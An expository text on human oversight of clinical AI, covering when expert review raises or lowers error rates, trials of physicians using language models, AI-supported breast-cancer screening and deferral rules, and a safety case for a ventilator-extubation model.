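Suppose a model errs at rate $e$. An expert reviews every output, corrects a share $c$ of the model's errors and spoils a share $f$ of its right answers. The final error rate is

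$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

After an expert reviews a model's outputs, the remaining errors are the ones she missed and the ones she introduced. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An expert who corrects 40% of them leaves 30. If she also changes 4% of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, she adds 38. The total is 68 errors, so her review has raised the error rate from 5% to 6.8%.

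Review lowers the error rate only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19. The expert must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but in the example she is only ten times as likely.

The same expert would improve a worse model:

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2% |
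| 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 4.6% |

Her review stops helping once the model's error rate falls below about 9%. If a hospital installed a better model but kept the same reviewers and procedure, review could therefore begin to do harm.

The table assumes that $c$ and $f$ stay the same as the model improves, which is unlikely. People may check less carefully when errors are rare, which would lower $c$. They may also disagree less often with a model they have learned to trust, which would lower $f$ and make review less harmful. A hospital has to measure both, and records of how often physicians override a model are not enough because they count corrections and new errors together.

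### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To combine studies that used different scales, the analysis used Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

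People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$). The second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because the better of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited from luck.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

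One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

The AI was wrong on 27% of the bird pictures, and participants working with it were wrong on 10%. They must therefore have corrected at least 63% of its wrong answers, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

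In the pooled results, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. But results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online workers. A hospital should give more weight to the finding about relative skill than to the overall average, and find out whether its physicians or its model is better at the task.

### Trials of physicians with language models

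A physician can describe a patient to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and ask for possible diagnoses. Trials have often found that the model alone does better than the physician who consults it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran an early trial in late 2023 with 50 US physicians. They gave half of them GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and everyone had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know each physician's group awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

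That result does not prove that the physicians rejected good advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a prompt refined in advance, while the physicians typed their own questions. The scoring also rewarded lists of evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model produces easily and a hurried physician may keep short. The estimate for GPT-4 alone comes from only three attempts at the six cases. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than unaided physicians, with an interval from 2 to 30.

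*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger benefit in a Pakistani trial that ended in May 2025. All the physicians first received training in using language models. Those who then had access to one scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Because both groups received the training, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from it. The physicians without a model also scored far lower than those in the American trial, which left more room for a model to help.

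In both trials, the physicians consulted a model that was usually better than they were at the test. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI loses accuracy in this situation. The trials do not show how the same physicians respond when the model is wrong.

### Planted errors

A second trial in Pakistan tested this in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's answers critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

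The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points averaged over all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Accuracy on the first-choice diagnosis fell further, by an adjusted 18.3 points over the six cases.

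Participants did not have to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger than the overall effect. The trial had no group that worked entirely without ChatGPT, so it did not test whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied errors that GPT-4 had made by itself. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step argument.

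The step-by-step arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over radiologists working alone. The other two formats produced smaller gains that could be due to chance. This result is more encouraging for explanations than the one for the Michigan heat maps, plausibly because a radiologist can check a written argument more easily than a coloured patch.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step arguments help physicians identify errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the step-by-step argument and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the list of five diagnoses, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice in 80%. The step-by-step format seems to have avoided the harm the list did, without making radiologists better at rejecting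 wrong answers than they were with no real explanation. Some of its benefit may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The format still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this.

### Loss of skill after routine use

The call workers in Allegheny County had learned their job without a risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would correct its errors equally well. Experienced physicians may lose a skill they stop practising, and trainees may never acquire it if they have always had a model.

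Most of the concern in medicine is about trainees. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop listing possible diagnoses themselves if they treat a model as a source of answers. It notes that such warnings come partly from opinion pieces and surveys, which cannot show that anyone's diagnoses have got worse. Simkute describes a related gap between generations, in which newer experts understand computers better than older ones but know less about their field.

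Average accuracy can hide a loss of skill. In the earlier example, the expert's review raised the error rate from 5% to 6.8%. If she lost the ability to judge cases herself and accepted every prediction, both $c$ and $f$ would fall to zero and the error rate would return to 5%. The hospital's figures would improve as she became less able to correct the model. The harm would appear only when the model broke down, or when patients changed in a way that made its predictions worse.

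The trials of physicians with language models cannot show whether routine use changes how well clinicians judge cases on their own, because each trial tested people in a short session. A suitable study would test clinicians without the model before they start using it and again after months of routine use, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. A hospital could do something similar by regularly giving its staff cases to judge without the model.

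### What the experiments leave out

A physician reading a written case can't examine the patient again, order another test, wait a few hours or ask a colleague, so she loses many of her usual ways to catch an error. The call workers had more to go on than a fixed description, and they often didn't follow wrong scores. Experts may therefore miss errors less often in practice than in vignette studies.

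Real work also has pressures that a vignette lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and lack of time increased reliance on automated advice. A physician with a full waiting room may check less than a volunteer who knows that researchers will grade her answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving physicians suggestions during a spoken consultation, and also found signs of over-reliance. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians could examine a mannequin and interact with a person playing the bedside nurse before choosing a treatment for sepsis. More experiments of this kind would show whether the information or the pressure missing from vignettes matters more.

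Twenty hours of training did not prevent the planted errors from doing harm. The training may have reduced the harm, but only a comparison with untrained physicians could show whether it did.

The direct evidence is better for changing what appears on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

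The cues may work less well on errors that a model makes by itself. Researchers had inserted the errors in the study, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. Language models may learn the same mistake from similar training material, and then the traffic light would be green when the advice was wrong. Another approach is to have people review only some cases. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model read chest X-rays first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians, and this arrangement did better than the model or the physicians alone.

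The formula also gives every error the same weight. In the example, review removes 20 errors and adds 38, so it still reduces harm if the errors it removes are, on average, more than 1.9 times as serious as those it adds. A physician who sometimes orders an unnecessary scan but catches a few heart attacks the model missed could easily meet that standard, while one who orders fewer scans but sends a few seriously ill patients home would not.

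Review can also protect against a fault like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose a fault raises the model's error rate from 5% to 30%. The same expert would bring it down to 20.8%, a reduction of 9.2 percentage points, but on ordinary days her review adds 1.8 points. Review therefore reduces total errors only if the fault is present more than about one day in six. For a reliable model, that makes review hard to justify unless the errors during a fault are much more serious or the expert's disagreements help engineers find the fault sooner.

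Finally, besides judging whether a score was accurate, the call workers had to consider the county's resources, any recent investigation of the family and what the caller had just told them. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker may trust the score as an estimate of risk and still have good reason not to follow it. Researchers who counted every such decision as an error would be judging the worker against a goal the county never set for her.

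## Breast-cancer screening with fewer readings by radiologists

Reviewing every output takes an expert's time, and when a model is reliable, the review can add more errors than it removes. Breast screening is a good place to test whether experts have to read every case in the same way. Programmes take the same kind of image of very large numbers of women, few of whom have cancer, and learn over the following years which women had it.

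European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. If either sees something suspicious, whether the woman is recalled for more tests usually depends on a discussion or a further opinion. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes this procedure as standard in most organised European programmes and as a strain on a workforce already short of radiologists. Double reading also misses many cancers; Germany's programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to figures in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

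### One radiologist or two

A program that scores mammograms for risk could help a hospital decide which ones need two radiologists. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 3% of examinations with the highest scores contained more than 80% of the cancers that screening had found.

The MASAI trial tested this idea at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images.

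*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, recalls and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening fails to find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one.

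| | With Transpara | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings, about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, and found 29% more cancers. Recalls increased, but the increase could be due to chance, and the number of healthy women recalled barely changed.

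Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, and treating those burdens patients without helping them. About half of the 23 were high-grade, the more worrying kind.

Interval cancers are a better test because they show what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with Transpara, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not establish that Transpara reduces the number of cancers missed.

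Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with Transpara. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women with Transpara and 93 without, so the two sensitivities are

$$\frac{338}{338+82}\approx 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{262}{262+93}\approx 73.8\%.$$

Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of those 76 were harmless, detecting them raised the sensitivity without helping anyone.

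MASAI also changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw on the screen. The marks on the images may account for many of the additional cancers detected, so the trial can't show what the scoring rule would have achieved alone.

### Radiologists' choices in the German study

PRAIM was a much larger study, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, but it was observational. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe how 119 radiologists used a program made by Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the authors.

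Two radiologists still read every examination. The program tagged 57% of examinations as normal and flagged the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the program judged a flagged examination unsuspicious, it then displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Showing the alert only after she had made her own judgement should make radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Follow-up is needed to show whether they were right to reject the others.

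Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the program. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the examinations read with the program included too many easy cases.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that the two groups were alike in the program's predictions and in which radiologists read the examinations. After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled slightly fewer women. Before weighting, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of about 8%, and recalls were higher with the program. More than half of the reported gain therefore depends on the correction. The correction passed several checks, including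 a test that replaced the program with a placebo and found almost no effect. Still, MASAI is stronger evidence because random assignment doesn't depend on knowing why radiologists chose as they did.

### When to pass a case to an expert

In MASAI, a second radiologist read every examination that scored 10. In learning to defer, the system uses data on both the model's errors and the expert's to determine which cases to pass to the expert.

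The older reject option considers only the model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to work by Chow in 1970. If consulting the expert has a fixed cost $c$, the model answers only when its confidence is at least $1-c$. This can send the expert cases on which she is even less reliable than the model. Mozannar and Sontag instead include her mistakes in the loss of the whole system. The best rule then passes on case $x$ when

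$$E[L_{\text{expert}} \mid x] + c(x) < E[L_{\text{model}} \mid x].$$

The left side contains the expected loss from the expert's answer and the cost of her time, and the right side contains the expected loss from the model's answer. If every error counts equally and her time is free, the case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

In an invented set of 10,000 examinations, 60 show cancer. The model gives a low score to 6,000 examinations, including 3 with cancer, and would clear them all. It gives a high score to the other 4,000, including 57 with cancer, and would recall all of those women. Suppose a reading costs 1 unit, a needless recall 20 and a missed cancer 3,000.

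For the low-scoring examinations, the model's three misses cause a loss of 9,000 units, or 1.5 per examination. A radiologist would miss one of the three cancers and recall 60 healthy women, a loss of 4,200 units, or 0.7 per examination. Reading each examination adds 1, which brings the radiologist's total to 1.7. The model should therefore clear these examinations, although the radiologist's mistakes alone would cause a smaller loss.

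For the high-scoring examinations, the model would recall 3,943 healthy women, at a cost of 19.7 per examination. If a radiologist read them and missed 10 cancers and recalled 130 healthy women, the cost would be 9.15 per examination, including the reading, so a radiologist should read them.

| Who decides | Readings | Missed cancers | Needless recalls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, every case | 0 | 3 | 3,943 | 87,860 |
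| Radiologist, every case | 10,000 | 11 | 190 | 46,800 |
| Radiologist, high scores only | 4,000 | 13 | 130 | 45,600 |

Deferral has the lowest cost, but it misses two more cancers than a radiologist who reads every examination. If the cost assigned to a missed cancer were above 3,600 units, the rule would send the low-scoring examinations to the radiologist too. No data set contains this cost, so the people who run the screening programme have to choose it, and their choice determines whether a radiologist looks at most women's mammograms.

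Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can be optimized for cases the expert gets wrong. A model trained this way may do badly on the cases the expert usually handles, which matters if the expert is away. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends deferral to a team, with a rule that assigns each case to the model or to a particular expert.

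### Why the estimates have to be stable

The rule for low scores in the invented example depends on a single cancer. If the radiologist found all three cancers instead of two, her cost would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 per examination, and she would read all 6,000 examinations under the rule. A hospital that bases its rule on a few past cancers could easily choose the wrong rule.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system designed for this problem. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model without changing it. To train CoDoC, a hospital needs the model's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinician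 at the scores where the clinician does better, given how the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms.

When the data include few cancers, many different cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates, so that each one also draws on cases with similar scores. With plenty of data, this made almost no difference compared with searching directly for the best cut-offs, but with only 26 cancers to learn from, smoothing worked better on new cases.

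Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the past records of 25,856 women in the UK. If it had passed cases to the usual double reading, recalls would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, with the same number of cancers found. They also tested it with five commercial programs that detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the two most accurate programs, even a rule tuned on the test cases would have gained almost nothing, because the radiologists' readings added little at any program score.

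A rule that suits one hospital this year may not suit another, or the same one next year. The mammography model, trained on British and American images, was less accurate for women at an American centre that was not in its training data. After the team trained the deferral rule on local cases, CoDoC still did better there than either the model or the radiologists. Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. If MASAI's rule stayed the same, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads would therefore fall from about 13% to 6.5%.

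### Examinations that no radiologist reads

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every examination. PRAIM's results give some idea of what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the program classifies as normal.

Radiologists using the program found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that it had tagged as normal. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 per cancer, compared with about 7 per cancer in the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had read none of the tagged examinations, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program.

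More careful readers might have found more than those 20 cancers. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the program classed as normal but they read without it, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when they used the program. The counts are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the program, but the difference is consistent with their looking less closely after seeing the tag.

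A Spanish trial, AITIC, has since tested autonomous reading on 31,301 women. Each mammogram went through standard double reading and a second process, in which the program cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* gives the planned cut-off as a Transpara score of 7. The trial's abstract, republished by France's Institut national du cancer, reports a 63.6% reduction in radiologists' workload. Cancer detection rose by over 15%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, but recalls also rose by around 14%. The calculation from PRAIM had suggested that recalls would fall. Because every woman in the Spanish trial also had a standard reading, radiologists could still find a cancer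 that the program had cleared, which they could not do in routine use.

Regulators have begun to allow such use. In October 2025, Vara received a European certificate for its program to act as an independent second reader. In September 2026 it received another that lets the program report clearly normal examinations that no radiologist has read. At least one radiologist must read every other examination, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* explains. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different way of using the program. The objection is fair, because PRAIM's figures for autonomous reading were calculated from what radiologists did when they read every examination.

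### Objections to removing the last reader

A new X-ray machine or a change in the women who attend can make a program's scores less reliable. Vara says it monitors the equipment, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists when these move outside set limits. This should catch a large, sudden fault, but a modest rise in missed cancers would be hard to detect. Across PRAIM, radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 examinations that the program classed as normal. A typical site screened about 40,000 women during the 20 months of the study, so it would expect about four such cancers. If the number doubled to eight, the site could not easily tell whether the rise was due to chance.

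Without a radiologist, those cancers would also be found later, as interval cancers or at the next screening round. Having radiologists read a random sample of cleared examinations would help only a little, because a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no cancer.

Rare cancers raise the problem Varshney identified with relying on a model's confidence, because a program may give a low score to a kind of tumour it has learned nothing about. Even large studies contain few examples. Of the 2,881 cancers in PRAIM, 48 were in a leftover category that included other malignant tumours, which is too few to show whether a normal tag is safe for any one type. Radiologists may do no better, because they also see few rare cancers.

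If a program clears a mammogram and the woman has cancer, no radiologist can explain the decision to her, because none made it. But people chose the cut-off and accepted that it would miss some cancers. They could answer for that choice if they stated beforehand how many misses they expected and why they found that number acceptable. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks, benefits and legal implications assessed, and then guidelines that define when AI may replace a reader. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that Vara says its monitoring system helped it meet the European Union's legal requirement for human oversight. Meeting that requirement does not determine who should explain a missed cancer to the woman.

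Deferral would also change the radiologist's work. In the invented example, she would go from finding cancer in at most 6 of every 1,000 mammograms to reading a set in which 14 of every 1,000 contain it. She might pay closer attention because cancers are less rare, or recall more healthy women because she expects to find something. Over several years, she might lose her sense of how much normal breasts vary. Any of these changes would alter the error rates on which the deferral rule depends. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested this, because their radiologists still read easy examinations, and CoDoC's results came from the past opinions of radiologists who had read the ordinary mix. A programme could add some low-scoring examinations to each radiologist's list, though this would use up some of the time saved.

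### Practice in 2026

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers that MASAI confirms a future role for AI-supported reading, but notes that the fall in interval cancers was not significant.

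MASAI gives programmes that now use double reading good grounds for dropping the second radiologist on most examinations. The case for dropping the only remaining radiologist is weaker. Vara's certificate applies throughout the European Union, but according to PharmaShots' *Vara Gains CE Certification for Autonomous Breast Cancer Screening AI*, use of the program depends on national guidelines and clinics' readiness. Before changing those guidelines, health authorities would want to know how many women whose mammograms the program classified as normal were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women in PRAIM for two to three years, which should provide a first answer.

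## A safety case for a model that advises on taking patients off ventilators

Screening programmes can follow women for years and count the cancers that the software missed. Engineers who build aircraft controls or medical devices usually have to justify a system before anyone's life depends on it. They write down what the system must do, then show that the design and the finished product meet those requirements.

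### Why a learned model breaks the usual chain

Safety engineers often picture their work as a V. On the way down, they break a general requirement into more detailed ones, turn those into a design and write the code. On the way up, they test the parts, and then the whole system, against the requirements. If an infusion pump must never exceed a set dose, engineers can point to the lines of code that enforce the limit and to the tests they ran to try to exceed it. If a test fails, they know where in the code to look.

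A learned model has no line of code for each requirement. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which covers physical systems such as automated vehicles and medical robots, treats the training examples as the model's specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. For inputs between the examples, engineers have to assume that the right answer also lies between the known ones, and that the model has learned this.

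Error rates also differ greatly between the two fields. The National Academies contrast an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with safety-critical systems, for which a common baseline is one error in a billion. To close that gap, other safeguards would have to catch all but one in 30 million of the classifier's errors.

A patient on a ventilator may breathe through a tube in the windpipe. If clinicians remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient stays uncomfortable and at risk of complications such as pneumonia. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety argument for a model that predicts when a patient is ready for extubation, the removal of the tube. The safety requirement is that the prediction be timely.

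Nobody has written a complete rule for the right moment to take a patient off a ventilator, so testers cannot trace "timely" to a part of the model. Developers often try to outperform clinicians instead, but Jia and colleagues point out that a clinician's performance varies over time and that clinicians may disagree about the best treatment.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case links claims about a system's safety to evidence through an argument. For an infusion pump, one claim might be that it never exceeds the set dose, and the evidence might be 10,000 tests in which it never did. The argument explains why those tests are enough, perhaps because they cover every setting. A critic can then dispute the test records, or accept them and object that nobody tested the pump with a low battery.

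Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which makes it hard to hide an unsupported claim. Rectangles contain claims, which branch into narrower claims until they reach circles that refer to evidence. A separate shape contains the strategy for splitting a claim, and a small diamond marks any unfinished part.

### The ventilator model

Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a type best known for recognising images, on intensive care records from the public database MIMIC-III. The network uses 25 features, such as age, heart rate and ventilator settings, to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. A score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue.

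| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

The convolutional network correctly ranks nearly ten more pairs of patients in every hundred than logistic regression does. On the pneumonia records a readable model matched the opaque ones, but here the opaque model appears to have a large advantage. However, Jia and colleagues left out of the comparison the kind of additive model that did well on pneumonia, although they list such models as interpretable. The random forest also scored below a single decision tree, which is unusual and may mean that the team put less effort into tuning the alternatives.

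The team also had to decide whether to train on patients who needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours. Some medical literature suggests that removing the tube early can cause this, so training on their records might lead the network to predict that patients are ready when they are not. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this test patient should stay on the ventilator.

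To investigate, they estimated how giving slightly more weight to one training patient $z$ would change the loss on the test patient:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

$\hat\theta$ is the network's weights after training, and $L$ is the loss. Each $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss on that patient fastest, and $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around $\hat\theta$. A positive result means the training patient makes the test prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had failed extubations, and the team left out all 15.

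Three failed extubations in 15 is hard to interpret without knowing their share among all the training patients. The team had also chosen a test patient for whom including the failed extubations had led to an error. Leaving them out addresses only extubation that came too early. Patient records clearly show a failed extubation, but not a tube that stayed in a day too long.

### What clinicians could check

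Nobody can read the network directly, so the team produced two kinds of post hoc explanation. One method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a reference input and divides the difference among the features. In a linear model, feature $d$ would receive the score

$$C_d = w_d\,(x_d - r_d),$$

where $w_d$ is its weight, $x_d$ the patient's value and $r_d$ the reference value. If a pressure setting has a weight of 0.1 and the patient's value is 10, it scores 1.0 against a reference of 0 but only 0.5 against a reference of 5. Jia and colleagues used the lowest value of each feature in the data as the reference and averaged the scores over all patients.

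The most important feature was how sedated or agitated the patient was. The next most important were the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, the peak pressure as the patient breathes in, and the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. The team compared this ranking with the medical literature, including a published weaning checklist, consulted clinicians, and concluded that it fitted clinical expectations. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to extracted rules for this purpose because clinicians agree more easily on which factors matter than on a rule for combining them.

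The other kind of explanation was the counterfactual, an altered version of a patient's record that reverses the model's prediction. The team generated three for a 78-year-old woman whom the model recommended keeping on the ventilator.

| | Actual record | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of oxygen supplied | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| End-of-breath pressure setting | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
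| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Other features changed | – | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Model's score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Each version changes at least five features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because a fragile model might reverse its prediction after a small change in one reading. But there are only three versions, so a smaller change could still reverse the prediction. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the whole model is robust.

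A clinician might also notice that in two of the versions in the table, the woman is still on pure oxygen, yet the model predicts that she is ready to come off the ventilator. Clinicians normally expect a patient to manage on much less oxygen first. The share of oxygen is on the checklist that the team used, and it ranks second among the model's features. The ranking shows that oxygen matters on average, but the model may still give it too little weight for this patient. Jia and colleagues do not discuss this.

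### One branch of the argument

The clinicians' review enters the safety case at the bottom of a long branch. From the top claim down to the evidence, the branch runs as follows:

1. The model meets the safety requirement for timely extubation.
2. The strategy is to argue for this through each phase of development.
3. In the last phase, verification and validation show that the model meets the requirement.
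4. As part of this, clinical validation shows that its output is clinically meaningful.
5. Its predictions have a valid association with the patient's clinical condition.
6. Clinical evidence supports the ranking of features.
7. The evidence is the ranking itself, with the literature and clinicians' opinions that agree with it.

The sixth claim is paired with another, that DeepLIFT was a reasonable way to produce the ranking. Other branches of the safety case cover accuracy, the choice of algorithm and the decision to leave out failed extubations.

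Claims higher in the safety case are much broader. The clinicians judged whether the model uses sensible information, while the top claim is that it gives the right answer at the right time. A ranking contains no information about timing, so that evidence has to come from the other branches. Jia and colleagues did not finish the branches on data quality and software correctness. They write that their evidence does not justify using the model on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

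### Where AMLAS calls on domain experts

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general process for building a safety case while developing the model. It mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into use. Developers work through six stages and return to an earlier one when they find a problem. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

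The work begins with scoping, in which developers describe the whole system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the model must meet. Domain experts can help set the acceptable level of risk, using what they know of the setting, the law and past failures. For a cancer-screening model, the description must include how closely an independent clinician will check the output. If developers rely on that check, they must also allow for automation bias.

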